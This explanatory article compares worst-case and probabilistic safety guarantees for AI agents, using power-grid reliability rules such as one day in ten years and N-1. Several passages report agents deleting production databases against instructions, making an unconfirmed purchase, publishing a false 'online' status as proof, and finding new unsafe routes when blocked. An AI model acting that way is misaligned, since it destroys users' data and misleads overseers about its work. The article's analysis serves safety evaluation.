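# Choosing between worst-case and probabilistic safety guarantees for autonomous AI actions

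## What does a safety guarantee for an AI agent promise?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or machinery without a person approving each one. Companies now give agents access to databases, payment accounts and household appliances. A safety guarantee is a promise to limit violations, which are actions or outcomes that break a stated safety rule. There are two broad kinds. A worst-case guarantee promises that no violation occurs under any condition in a stated set. A probabilistic guarantee promises that the probability, frequency or severity of violations stays within a stated limit.

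Engineers faced this choice long before AI. Electricity planners in North America use a worst-case rule when they design the grid to keep working after the loss of any one major component. They also use a probabilistic rule that accepts a supply shortage on about one day in ten years. Whether either kind of rule suits an AI agent depends first on what the developer is promising.

### Agents and autonomous actions

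Definitions of "agent" vary. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required four properties instead of choosing one definition: little human oversight, pursuit of high-level goals, the ability to change things through tools, and enough generality to handle vague instructions. In practice, they looked for write access to a computer and at least three tool calls without step-by-step direction.

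*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an AI agent as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools and lets it choose among actions. The request covers only agents whose actions make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". This is a good working test of what counts as an action. Sending an email passes the test, but drafting one inside the agent's own workspace doesn't, because the draft changes nothing outside it.

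Autonomy is a matter of degree. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a highly autonomous agent as one that decides and executes on its own, and a less autonomous agent as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. The same software can run either way, so it is more useful to ask whether a particular action was autonomous, meaning that nobody approved it before it took effect. Less error is tolerable when nobody approves actions first. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable on its own.

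The clearest cases of harm come from software administration. Rabanser and colleagues cite an agent from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database, the live one a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped another company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Agents now shop as well, according to NIST, and Rabanser and colleagues mention a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation.

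Grid operators are more cautious. Each night, agents at the California grid operator check more than 500 requests to take generators or lines out of service, in under eight minutes, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive of the company that built the system. The agents flag problems but do not switch anything, and human reviewers keep final authority. Researchers give agents more control in simulation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that can adjust generators, switch lines, control voltage and cut customers' supply. In one trial it disconnected a line, detected excess voltage at two points of the network, turned down the generators and re-ran the calculation to confirm that the problem was gone.

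### One rule, stated three ways

Take the rule "never delete a customer's records without authorisation", which is close to the one that the Replit agent broke.

Under a worst-case guarantee, a developer might promise that the agent will not delete a customer's record without authorisation, whatever instruction, document or error message reaches it through its standard tools. A single unauthorised deletion under those conditions would prove the promise false. Test results alone can hardly support this promise, since no test covers every possible document. The developer would more likely rely on a barrier, such as a database login without permission to delete records.

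A probabilistic guarantee might state that, in any one task, the agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 probability of deleting a customer's record without authorisation. The highest violation probability that the parties accept is called the tolerance, written ε. One deletion does not break the promise, so a customer who loses records has a complaint under the guarantee only if such losses turn out to be more common than the tolerance allows. The size of the loss does not matter either, because deleting a single record and deleting a whole database each count as one violation.

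A limit on average harm in the worst outcomes (what finance calls conditional value at risk) accounts for how much harm a violation does, which a limit on probability alone does not. For example, it could require that, in the 1 in 1,000 tasks where an agent wrongly deletes the most records, the average loss be no more than ten records. If two agents each break the rule in exactly 1 task in 10,000, both meet the probability limit, even if one deletes 50 records each time and the other deletes a million. Violations make up one in ten of the worst 1 in 1,000 tasks, so the average loss across those tasks is 5 records for the first agent, which passes, and 100,000 for the second, which fails.

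Existing measurements of agents have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, partly on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. They measured how often agents broke rules separately from how severe the violations were, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks, so the combined score cannot replace a limit on the worst outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good average behaviour cannot hide a rare catastrophe.

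### What every guarantee must fix

The three versions above are still loose. To be checkable, a guarantee has to settle five things:

- the violation: which actions or outcomes break the rule
- the conditions covered: the inputs, tools, faults and attacks under which the promise holds
- the unit of exposure: whether the limit applies per action, per task or per year
- the tolerance: how much violation the parties accept, which is zero for a worst-case guarantee
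- the confidence level: how sure the evidence makes us that the true violation probability is within the tolerance

The violation is hard to define precisely. Does "delete" include overwriting a record, or moving it to an archive that empties itself after 30 days? If a customer's email contains the words "please remove my account", is that authorisation? A developer who wants software to enforce the rule must also translate it from English into a formal language, and language models are poor at this so far. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations had the right meaning.

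What a safety guarantee promises can depend mostly on its conditions, which are easy to overlook. Rabanser and colleagues measured agents under natural variation and accidental faults but excluded deliberate attacks. That scope is reasonable for a study of reliability, but a bank could learn little from the resulting violation rate about what happens when a fraudster writes the agent's incoming mail. In its request, NIST places this kind of hijacking near the top of its concerns.

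Perhaps the easiest mistake is to leave out the unit of exposure, which can make the guarantee meaningless. Suppose a developer says only that the probability of an unauthorised deletion is "at most 1 in 10,000". A customer who runs the agent on 500 tasks a day, with 40 actions per task, cannot tell whether that limit applies to each task or each action.

| Unit the developer had in mind | Exposure in a year | Expected violations a year, at the limit |
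|---|---|---|
| per action | 7,300,000 actions | 730 |
| per task | 182,500 tasks | about 18 |
| per year | 1 year | 0.0001 |

The same sentence could describe two deletions a day or one in ten thousand years. Some published safety figures also leave out the unit. Rabanser and colleagues quote a US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which includes the unit. They also quote a dangerous-failure probability below 10⁻⁵ for SIL 4, the strictest grade in an industrial safety standard, but give no unit. A reader cannot tell from the number alone whether it applies to an hour, a year or each time the safety equipment has to work.

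A good safety figure per action also does not guarantee a good figure per task. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment on τ-bench in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguard blocked one unsafe route, the agents found another. This is a single study in a narrow setting, and an uncompleted task is not the same as a harmful one.

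The tolerance describes the agent's behaviour, while the confidence level describes the evidence about that behaviour. They are easy to confuse because both are usually percentages. Suppose a developer tests an agent on 1,000 independent tasks and sees no violations. If the true violation rate were 1 in 1,000, ten times the tolerance in the example, the developer would still have about a 37% chance of seeing none. The test therefore gives only weak support for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

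Evidence also has to come from a source the agent cannot alter. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) ran agents through simulated power cuts in a smart home. One agent could not reconnect a television plug, so it published a message marking the plug as online and later relied on that message as proof that the plug worked. If the researchers had counted failures only from the home's status records, they would have missed this one.

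A customer could hold a developer to a promise that has all five parts, such as this one: "When the agent works on the customer database through its standard tools, and no attacker controls its inputs, it deletes or overwrites a record without the account holder's written approval in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks, and tests support this limit at 95% confidence."

A worst-case guarantee tolerates no failures under its stated conditions, but the real world may not stay within those conditions, and the barrier meant to prevent failures may not work as designed. Few developers publish enough for an outsider to judge either a worst-case or a probabilistic guarantee. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than just the underlying model, for only four of the 30 agents in their index.

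### Why compare agents with the electricity grid?

Load is the electricity that customers draw from the grid at a given moment, or the equipment that draws it. Supply has to match load continuously. When supply falls short and reserves run out, operators use load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, defines a contingency in its *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) as the unexpected failure or outage of a component such as a generator, a transmission line or a switch.

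Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes an event in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026 that shows how load and contingencies interact. After a fault on a 230-kilovolt line, many data centres switched to their own backup power. Roughly 3,000 megawatts of load left the grid at once, and its frequency jumped because generators were suddenly producing more than customers were using. The line fault was a contingency, and the loss of load was not load shedding because no operator ordered it.

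In experiments, agents already shed load on a small scale. In the smart-home tests of Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, agents had to make limited battery power last through a power cut while keeping critical devices running. One agent turned off the fridge, although the home's settings marked it as critical because of the food inside. A rule that only required agents to shed load when power is short would not have caught this error, because saving power was legitimate and the agent's mistake was in which device it turned off.

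The power grid is a useful comparison partly because its planners have worked with both kinds of guarantee for decades and have had to explain both to regulators and the public. They have also learned to attach conditions to absolute language. NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2009) defines adequacy as the ability to supply customers "at all times", taking into account scheduled outages and "reasonably expected" unscheduled ones. People also want to use AI on the grid, and they disagree about the standard it should meet. Dalrymple (2025) argues in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that "probably safe" is not good enough there.

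The comparison is limited, partly because a grid consists of known components. A planner can list the generators, lines and transformers, remove each in turn from a computer model and check whether the rest of the grid keeps working. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that reads arbitrary text, because any sentence in any document might trigger a deletion. The agent's own behavior is also less predictable. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under the same conditions and found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs.

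The other difference is that generators have long failure records. The electricity industry began collecting data on generator performance in 1963 and expanded the effort in 1982, according to NERC's *Generating Availability Data System (GADS)*. The collection contains complete operating histories for more than 8,000 generating units, which represent over 90% of installed capacity in the United States and Canada, according to NERC's *GADS Data Reporting Instructions*. Reporting has been mandatory for conventional units of 20 megawatts and larger since January 2013. A planner can therefore estimate the outage rate of a given type of generator from years of operation.

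Agents have no comparable record, and even a diligent operator would struggle to build one because the agents keep changing. When Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used an optimisation tool to rewrite the agents' instructions without changing the underlying models, one model went from meeting 84% of critical demand during power cuts to meeting 62%, although it improved by another measure, ending with more battery charge. Failure rates from before the rewrite would have been a poor guide to the agent's behaviour afterwards. Many operators may not even have the data to calculate such rates. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reports an expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

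## How did grid planners settle on one day in ten years?

Grid planners have to decide years in advance how much generating capacity a region needs. If they build too little, operators will have to cut power to some customers when several generators are broken on a hot afternoon, but if they build too much, customers pay for plants that hardly ever run. Since the 1960s, most North American planners have aimed to limit supply shortages to an average of no more than one day in ten years. In a review of such criteria, the Energy Systems Integration Group, or ESIG (2024), says this is still the most common one and notes that the choice of criterion influences billions of dollars of investment.

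Planners express the rule as a loss of load expectation (LOLE), the expected number of days a year on which supply falls short of demand. One day in ten years is an LOLE of 0.1 days a year. The method's origin is well documented, but the reason for choosing 0.1 is not.

### From the 1930s to the 1960s

Most of what is known about the number comes from Roy Billinton of the University of Saskatchewan and Kelvin Chu of General Electric. *Early Evolution of LOLP* (Billinton and Chu, 2015) drew on a bibliography that Billinton presented in 1966. Their later presentation, *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods*, explains what they looked for in each paper: whether the author used the method, whether he gave an acceptable level of risk, and whether he justified that level.

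Engineers became interested in probability methods around 1933 but published little until 1947, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers held a session on the subject in Chicago. One of the papers, by G. Calabrese, set out the calculation that became LOLE. Calabrese used a probabilistic model of generators and demand to find the average number of days on which peak demand would exceed the available capacity (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2021, *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric*).

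None of the 1947 papers proposed one day in ten years. Calabrese worked examples with daily shortage probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 but did not choose among them. H. P. Seelye thought a shortage every 20, 30 or 50 years might be reasonable. E. S. Loane and C. W. Watchorn gave an acceptable range of one day in 27 to 88 years, and implied that one day in 8.66 years would be undesirable. All of them thought the level should depend on judgement and local conditions.

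In 1950 Watchorn recommended one day in eight to ten years, and his worked example used 8.66 years, a figure he had treated as undesirable three years earlier. When Calabrese suggested one day in 50 years, Watchorn replied that one day in ten was "both reasonable and adequate" and cited three of his own papers. Billinton and Chu checked those papers and found the recommendation in them, but no explanation of how or why he had chosen it.

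Other engineers used one day in 7 years or one day in 14.6 years, and one pair proposed a limit of one shortage in 5 years. They also disagreed on how many days to count, since some left out weekends and holidays and used about 255 days a year. In 1957 L. K. Kirchmayer and colleagues planned for roughly one day in ten years but asked for a better standard that would balance the losses from shortages against the cost of preventing them. Watchorn answered, without giving a calculation, that one day in ten years was already close to such a standard.

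In 1960 a working group of the institute compared three ways of measuring reliability. It recommended no level and wrote that any choice would require "informed judgement". Nearly every paper after that used one day in ten years anyway. Also in 1960, Watchorn described that level as generally accepted, but conceded that planners might save enough money to justify abandoning it. Four years later he quoted it without qualification.

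It is fairly clear who first proposed the number and when it spread, but nobody has found a calculation that shows why it should be ten years instead of five or twenty. Rocha Garrido (2022), in *Education*, a presentation for the mid-Atlantic grid operator PJM, suggests that early computing limits played a part. This is plausible because engineers did most of these calculations by hand or on desk calculators until about 1954. PJM's members approved the standard in the early 1970s, and Rocha Garrido writes that PJM knows of no cost-benefit study that justifies it. Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011), in *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, found only one justification in the literature they surveyed, which was that customers were used to roughly that level of reliability.

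### Calculating LOLE for a small system

On a hypothetical grid, demand peaks at 300 megawatts (MW) every day. Each generator produces 100 MW and is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. The grid therefore needs at least three working generators each day.

With five generators, there is a shortage when three or more are out. There are ten ways to pick which three fail, so the probability that exactly three are out is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.00113. Adding the probabilities that four or all five are out gives 0.00116. Multiplying by 365 days gives an LOLE of about 0.42 days a year, four times the limit.

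With six generators, a shortage occurs only when four or more are out. The same calculation gives a daily probability of about 0.000086 and an LOLE of about 0.03 days a year. A planner who follows the standard must therefore build the sixth generator.

| Generators | Capacity above peak demand | Probability of a shortage on a given day | LOLE (days a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 14.3% | 52 |
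| 4 | 33% | 1.4% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.12% | 0.42 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.009% | 0.03 |

Planners call the capacity above peak demand the reserve margin. The margin here is 100%, far higher than any large grid needs, because this grid has so few generators. If peak demand were 3,000 MW, 38 generators of the same kind would meet the standard, a margin of 27%. Real grids can also import power from their neighbours. In an illustration by Carden and colleagues, a large grid with moderate help from its neighbours needs a 15% margin, while a small grid with limited help needs 23%.

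The answer also depends on the planner's inputs. Suppose demand reaches 400 MW on one day in ten. Six generators then give an LOLE of 0.11 days a year, and the standard requires a seventh. Billinton and Chu note that in real studies, a planner who allows for errors in the demand forecast will calculate a higher LOLE for the same grid than one who doesn't. Two grids with a calculated LOLE of 0.1 may therefore not be equally reliable. LOLE also doesn't reflect how much power is missing on a shortage day, which is one reason some planners now use other measures alongside it.

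### Why 0.1 days a year is not 2.4 hours a year

Converting one day in ten years to 2.4 hours a year seems harmless, because a tenth of a day is 2.4 hours. *ODITY Threshold Interpretations* (2022), from WECC, the reliability organisation for the western grid, treats one day in ten years as 24 hours in ten years. The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator north of Texas, has also used a limit of 2.4 hours a year.

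The conversion is wrong because LOLE counts the days with a shortage, not how long the shortages last. A day with one hour of shortage counts the same as a day with ten. In slides for the same project, Tindemans, Stephen and Figueroa Acevedo (2021) compare this to a desert weather bureau that has recorded ten days of rain in 100 years. From that record, one could expect a tenth of a rainy day per year, but not 2.4 hours of rain, because a day counts as rainy however long it rains.

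A limit of 2.4 hours a year is much weaker than a limit of 0.1 days a year. As Stephen and colleagues explain, a grid could meet the hourly limit with one-hour shortages on 24 different days in ten years. The two limits would match only if every shortage lasted a full day, and real shortages are usually much shorter. For PJM, Rocha Garrido equates 0.1 days a year with about 0.36 hours a year. No single conversion factor works for every grid, because shortages vary in length.

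The difference would change the decision in the invented system. If each shortage there lasts three hours, five generators give about 1.3 hours of shortage a year. This is well under a limit of 2.4 hours, so a planner using that limit would not build the sixth generator.

The confusion affects a lot of capacity on real grids. In a simulation by Carden and colleagues, a grid with about 40,000 MW of capacity needed a 14.5% reserve margin to limit shortages to one in ten years, but only 10% to limit them to 2.4 hours a year, a difference of about 1,600 MW of generators. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Metrics Explainers* also distinguishes a limit of one shortage event in ten years from a limit of one day, because two separate shortages can happen on the same day. A survey described in The Brattle Group's *Report by Brattle Economists Reveals Significant Variations in Resource Adequacy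 Requirements* found that differences in definitions and accounting shift reserve margins by more than five percentage points across North America.

Further conversions create more room for error. WECC turns its 2.4 hours into a limit for each hour of the year. In one place it gives this limit as meeting demand 99.8% of the time, which implies a shortage probability of 0.2%, but in another it gives a shortage probability of 0.02%. The second figure is about right, since 2.4 hours is 0.027% of a year.

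### How costly would outages have to be?

Economists instead start with what a shortage costs customers. The value of lost load is the amount customers would pay to avoid losing one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity, the energy that one megawatt supplies in an hour.

Let C be the yearly cost of keeping one more megawatt of capacity available, V the value of lost load, and H the number of hours of shortage a year. In each of those hours, the extra megawatt supplies one MWh that customers would otherwise have lost, so it saves them V × H a year. It is worth adding as long as V × H is greater than C. Each addition also makes shortages rarer, which lowers the value of the next one. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

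H = C / V

Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft (2013), in *Capacity Market Fundamentals*, give an example in which capacity costs $80,000 per megawatt-year and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs customers $20,000. They leave out fuel because a generator that runs for only a few hours a year burns very little. If there are five hours of shortage a year, another megawatt saves $100,000 and is worth building. At four hours, it saves $80,000, exactly what it costs. The best number of shortage hours is therefore above zero unless capacity is free.

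The formula also gives the outage cost at which one day in ten years is the right level. If capacity costs $100,000 per megawatt-year and the standard leaves 0.3 hours of shortage a year, the figure Carden and colleagues found for their simulated grid, then V = $100,000 / 0.3, or about $333,000 per MWh.

Published estimates are much lower. The Brattle Group's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), based on a survey of Texas customers, puts the value at $35,685 per MWh for an unannounced one-hour outage on a weekday afternoon. The Southwest Power Pool uses a similar figure, $32,503. According to Utility Dive, the Texas utility commission adopted the Brattle analysis in August 2024. The invented case implies a value about nine times as high. This is consistent with the estimate in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Reconsidering Resource Adequacy, Part 1* (2010) that the standard is perhaps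 ten times stricter than its benefits can justify.

At $35,685 per MWh, the formula allows 2.8 hours of shortage a year. By coincidence, this is close to the 2.4 hours that planners get by misreading the standard.

The economic rule gives a similar answer for the invented system. With three-hour shortages, the sixth generator would prevent customers from losing about 120 MWh a year. That is worth about $4.3 million at the Texas value, but the generator costs $10 million a year. The fifth generator saves far more than it costs, so planners following the rule would stop at five.

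A single value of lost load leaves out big differences between customers, though. The Brattle Group estimated $3,964 per MWh for households, $22,721 for medium and large businesses, and $666,907 for small businesses. The last figure is so high partly because small businesses use little electricity, so even a moderate loss is large per MWh. One day in ten years looks far too strict for households and too lax for small businesses, but grid operators usually can't cut off one customer without cutting off the neighbors. The estimates are also uncertain. Only 3% of the households invited in areas with competing electricity retailers completed the survey, and the value for all customers falls to $13,340 per MWh if the outage lasts four hours.

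### What the Brattle and Astrapé studies found

The formula assumes that the only benefit of extra capacity is fewer outages. The consulting firms Brattle and Astrapé tested a broader version in several studies. They simulated a grid thousands of times under different weather, demand growth and generator failures, and added up the costs at each reserve margin. They looked for the margin with the lowest average cost.

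| Study | Grid | Margin with the lowest average cost | Margin for one day in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carden and colleagues, 2011 | Simulated, about 40,000 MW | 12% | 14.5% |
| Newell and colleagues, 2014 | Texas | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| Carden and Dombrowsky, 2021 | Texas | 11% | above 12.25% |

Newell, Spees and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Economically Optimal Reserve Margin in ERCOT*, found that the traditional standard required a reserve margin of 14.1% in Texas, while the lowest-cost margin was 10.2%. Meeting the standard would cost only about $100 million more a year, compared with total system costs of more than $35 billion. Costs varied little between margins of 8% and 14%.

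When Carden and Dombrowsky (2021) wrote *Estimation of the Market Equilibrium and Economically Optimal Reserve Margins*, Texas had no required reserve margin and relied on high prices during shortages to attract investors. They predicted that the market would settle at a margin of 12.25%, above their lowest-cost level of 11%. Even at that margin, shortages would occur on 0.5 days a year, five times the usual limit. They valued lost load at $9,000 per MWh, about a quarter of the value in the 2024 survey, so their lowest-cost margin is probably too low by today's figures.

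The 2011 study by Carden and colleagues suggests that outages may be a small part of the cost of having too little capacity. When they counted only lost load and the cost of new generators, the best reserve margin was 9%. It rose to 12% when they included the cost of running expensive old plants and buying emergency power from neighbours. They point to the California energy crisis of 2000–2001, when operators cut off only about 8,000 MWh. Even at $10,000 per MWh, that loss comes to $80 million, while estimates of the crisis's total cost run to about $50 billion.

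The $333,000 figure is therefore too high as an estimate of what the standard implies about outages, because part of an extra generator's value comes from avoiding these purchases. But this argument is stronger for a utility's customers than for society as a whole, because when a utility pays a neighbour an extreme price for emergency power, much of the money its customers lose goes to the seller.

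In the experience of Carden and colleagues, the margin required by one day in ten years can be several percentage points above or below the economic one, depending on the grid's size, connections and mix of generators, so the standard isn't too strict for every grid.

### Reasons to choose a stricter level

It usually costs less to have slightly too much capacity than slightly too little. Billinton and Chu describe a study for Ontario Hydro, the province's utility, which compared reserve margins from 18% to 38%. Total costs barely changed near the lowest-cost margin, but rose faster below that margin than above it. The planners chose the more reliable end of the range where costs barely changed, partly to cover risks their model left out.

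Customers may also want protection from a very bad year, even if it raises their average bill. In simulations by Carden and colleagues, a 12% margin left a 1% chance that the costs of scarce power would exceed $1.3 billion in a year, and the worst simulated year cost $8.3 billion. At a 15% margin, those figures fell to $359 million and $4.0 billion. The extra generators would cost about $110 million a year, adding less than 1% to customers' bills. When the researchers minimised the cost of a one-in-twenty bad year instead of the average year, the best margin was 15%, slightly above what the one-day-in-ten-years standard required. They acknowledge that any adjustment for risk is subjective.

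Model errors are another reason for caution. Carden and colleagues took the daily and seasonal pattern of demand from five different years and scaled each one to the same peak and the same yearly total. The margin needed to meet the standard still ranged from 8% to 14%, depending on the year. They also found that large amounts of capacity were out of service at the same time more often than a common calculation method predicted, partly because extreme weather can disable many generators at once.

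The calculation for the invented system treats generator failures as independent. But a freeze that disabled four of the six generators on one day every five years would add 0.2 days a year to the LOLE, twice the allowance. A higher reserve margin protects well against errors in the demand forecast, but less well against this kind of failure, because the extra generators may freeze too.

Planners and regulators also have their own reasons to be cautious, because they have to answer for every shortage while customers pay for the capacity that prevents it. Public Utilities Fortnightly argues that the standard may therefore make more sense for them than for customers. Carden and colleagues estimate that one shortage in ten years means about one minute without power per customer per year, compared with about seven minutes under the 2.4-hour reading. Customers would hardly notice the difference,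 since faults on local distribution lines already cut their power for about 150 minutes a year. Cramton and colleagues expect the choice to remain political, because whoever takes the blame for blackouts will want a say in the numbers and will usually get it.

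## Why do grids also plan for the loss of any single component?

A region with plenty of generators can still black out. When a transmission line fails, the power it was carrying shifts almost instantly to other lines. If this overloads a second line, automatic protection disconnects it too, which shifts more power onto the rest. LOLE misses most of this danger because it reflects little about how the network responds to a sudden failure.

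*Data Development and Composite Probabilistic Adequacy Evaluation* (McCalley and Goossen, 2025) distinguishes adequacy, which means having enough supply, from security, which means withstanding sudden disturbances. Planners check security mainly with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any one listed component. This is a worst-case guarantee whose stated conditions are the listed contingencies. A plan that fails under one contingency fails the test, however unlikely that contingency is.

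### How an N-1 check works

Suppose a city uses 300 MW. Two lines, each able to carry 200 MW, connect it to the wider grid, and it has a 100 MW power station that is expensive to run. The cheapest plan is to leave the station off and import everything, with 150 MW on each line.

To check this plan, an engineer takes the following steps:

1. List the contingencies, which here are the loss of either line or of the power station.
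2. Remove one of these components from a computer model of the grid, along with anything that automatic protection would disconnect at the same time.
3. Recalculate the flows and voltages, and compare them with their limits.
4. Do the same for every other contingency on the list.
5. If any case fails, change the plan and run all the cases again, because a change that solves one problem may cause another.

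The cheapest plan fails because if one line is lost, the other would have to carry 300 MW. The second plan, in which the station produces 100 MW, passes. The city then imports only 200 MW, which either line could carry alone, and if the station is lost, the two lines together can bring in 300 MW. This added security costs whatever it takes to run the station.

On a real grid, engineers also simulate the first seconds after a failure to check that generators keep turning in step and that oscillations die away. Control rooms repeat the basic check throughout the day, typically every 5 or 10 minutes according to EPRI, the US power industry's research institute. They have to repeat it because the result changes as soon as something breaks. If the city loses one line, it still has power, but it would lose power if the second line failed before someone repaired the first or found another source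 of supply.

### Which failures the North American standard covers

NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001) sets the current rules for planners. It covers much more than single failures, sorting events into categories and setting different requirements for each.

| Category | What fails | Can the plan rely on load shedding? |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer or voltage-control device | No |
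| P2 | A section of a substation, or a circuit breaker | Mostly only at 300 kilovolts (kV) or below |
| P3 | A generator and then, after operators have adjusted the grid, another component | No |
| P4 | A component, plus a circuit breaker that sticks | Mostly only at 300 kV or below |
| P5 | A component, plus part of its protection system | Only at 300 kV or below |
| P6 | A line or transformer and then, after adjustments, another | Yes |
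| P7 | Two lines on the same towers | Yes |
| Extreme events | For example, a whole power station, or the damage from a hurricane or cyberattack | No required level of performance |

The grid must stay stable after any event from P1 to P7, without cascading failures, even where the plan can include load shedding. Despite the "no" entries, US planners can sometimes rely on shedding up to 75 MW after holding open meetings about it. When a simulation shows that the grid would fail a requirement, the planner must write a plan to fix the problem. For extreme events, the planner only has to study the worst ones and, if they would cause a cascade, evaluate measures that might reduce the risk, but nobody has to carry out those measures.

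The origin of N-1 is harder to trace than that of the one-day-in-ten-years criterion. The rule is older than this NERC standard, whose first version took effect in April 2005 and whose present version took effect in July 2023. *Current practices, drivers and barriers for new reliability standards* (Haarla, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2014) reports that European operators tightened their N-1 policy in 2009 after large disturbances in 2003 and 2006. The policy's main goal was to stop one operator's failure from spreading across a border.

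The categories in TPL-001 reflect a judgement about probability. McCalley and Goossen point out that the standard generally requires better performance after more likely contingencies, which makes it risk-based in spirit, although each case ends in a pass or a fail. The European guidance that Haarla and colleagues quote explicitly defines the risk of an event as its probability multiplied by the energy that customers would lose, and its stated aim is "reliability, but not at any price". Operators do not have to plan for the loss of an entire power station with several generators, because it is extremely unlikely and preparing for it would cost too much.

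Whoever writes the list therefore decides which events are too unlikely to guard against, usually without stating a probability. Under TPL-001, planners then narrow the list to the events they expect to be most severe, simulate those, and record their reasons for choosing them. The guarantee also depends on whether they chose the right events.

### Passing N-1 with too few generators

In the previous section's invented example, any three of the 100 MW generators can meet peak demand, so a system with four of them passes a simple N-1 test. But its LOLE is about 5.1 days a year, 51 times the limit.

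The two results differ because the N-1 test starts with every generator working. On about 19% of days, at least one of the four generators is already out, so the loss of another would cause a shortage. The N-1 test also doesn't account for how often generators fail. If each were out of service 20% of the time instead of 5%, the system would still pass the test but would run short on about 66 days a year.

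This simplifies real practice. Planners use N-1 mainly to test the network that carries the power, not to decide how much generation to build. TPL-001 also covers the loss of a second generator (category P3), and the four-generator system would fail that test because it would be 100 MW short. A fifth generator would cover the shortfall, but the system would still exceed the LOLE limit.

A system can also pass the probabilistic test but fail N-1. Suppose a town gets all its power through one cable, which fails on one day in 5,000. The town's LOLE is about 0.07 days a year, which is within the limit, but a single failure would leave the whole town without power.

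### How risk varies between plans that pass

Two plans that both pass N-1 can carry very different risks. Suppose each line into the invented city has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour in calm weather, and a 1 in 100 chance in a storm. For simplicity, assume the lines fail independently and the power station never fails. If the city imports 200 MW, it loses that supply only if both lines fail. If it imports 205 MW, the loss of one line would overload the other, and the operator would have to cut off 5 MW of demand.

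| Weather | Imports | N-1 result | Average demand cut off in that hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 200 MW | Pass | 0.002 kW |
| Calm | 205 MW | Fail | 1 kW |
| Storm | 200 MW | Pass | 20 kW |

The same plan is ten thousand times riskier in the storm than in calm weather, yet it passes both times. The plan that fails in calm weather is a twentieth as risky as the one that passes in the storm. The real gap would probably be wider, because a storm that brings down one line often brings down the other.

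Models of larger grids show the same pattern. In 2007 Kirschen and Jayaweera charted the expected cost of outages at different operating points, along with the N-1 limits. The lines of equal risk did not follow the limits, and Haarla and colleagues conclude from this that N-1 does not guarantee a constant level of risk.

McCalley and Goossen show a similar chart, which plots demand at two places on a grid. Five points, A to E, mark the boundary between plans that pass and plans that fail. Risk is lower at A and E than at B, C and D, although all five have the same status under the pass-or-fail test. Some plans inside the boundary are also riskier than others outside it. An operator at a low-risk part of the boundary may therefore be paying for expensive local generation that prevents very little harm. The test also gives no warning when an operator is at a high-risk part.

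To measure the difference, McCalley and Goossen use a risk score that combines each contingency's probability with the severity of the overloads or low voltages it would cause. They applied the score and the standard pass-or-fail test to part of the New York Power Authority's network. They also calculated LOLE, using the same subsystem and a simplified 500-node model of New York's grid. They recommend initially running the risk score alongside existing control-room software rather than replacing N-1 with it.

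### Why operators have kept N-1

N-1 measures risk poorly, but operators still use it. Haarla and colleagues asked nine grid operators in northern, central and eastern Europe why, as part of GARPUR, an EU-funded project to develop probabilistic reliability standards. All nine used N-1 in some form. They thought probabilistic rules might let them use the grid more fully, balance cost and reliability better, and find out how reliable the grid actually was. But they also thought the methods were laborious and slow, and that they lacked the data.

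The data problem is serious because individual lines rarely fail. McCalley and Goossen estimate a component's failure rate by dividing the number of outages by the total time that similar components were in service. Because a single utility may have only a handful of outages to count, they add records from other regions, weighting each by the inverse square of its distance from New York. This produces steadier estimates, but it assumes that a line in Pennsylvania fails for much the same reasons as one in New York.

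Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was, but the number of cases still grows quickly. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures to simulate and 499,500 possible pairs of failures. For each case, a risk calculation also needs an estimate of how many customers would lose power and for how long, which depends partly on how operators react. The nine operators named this as one of the difficulties.

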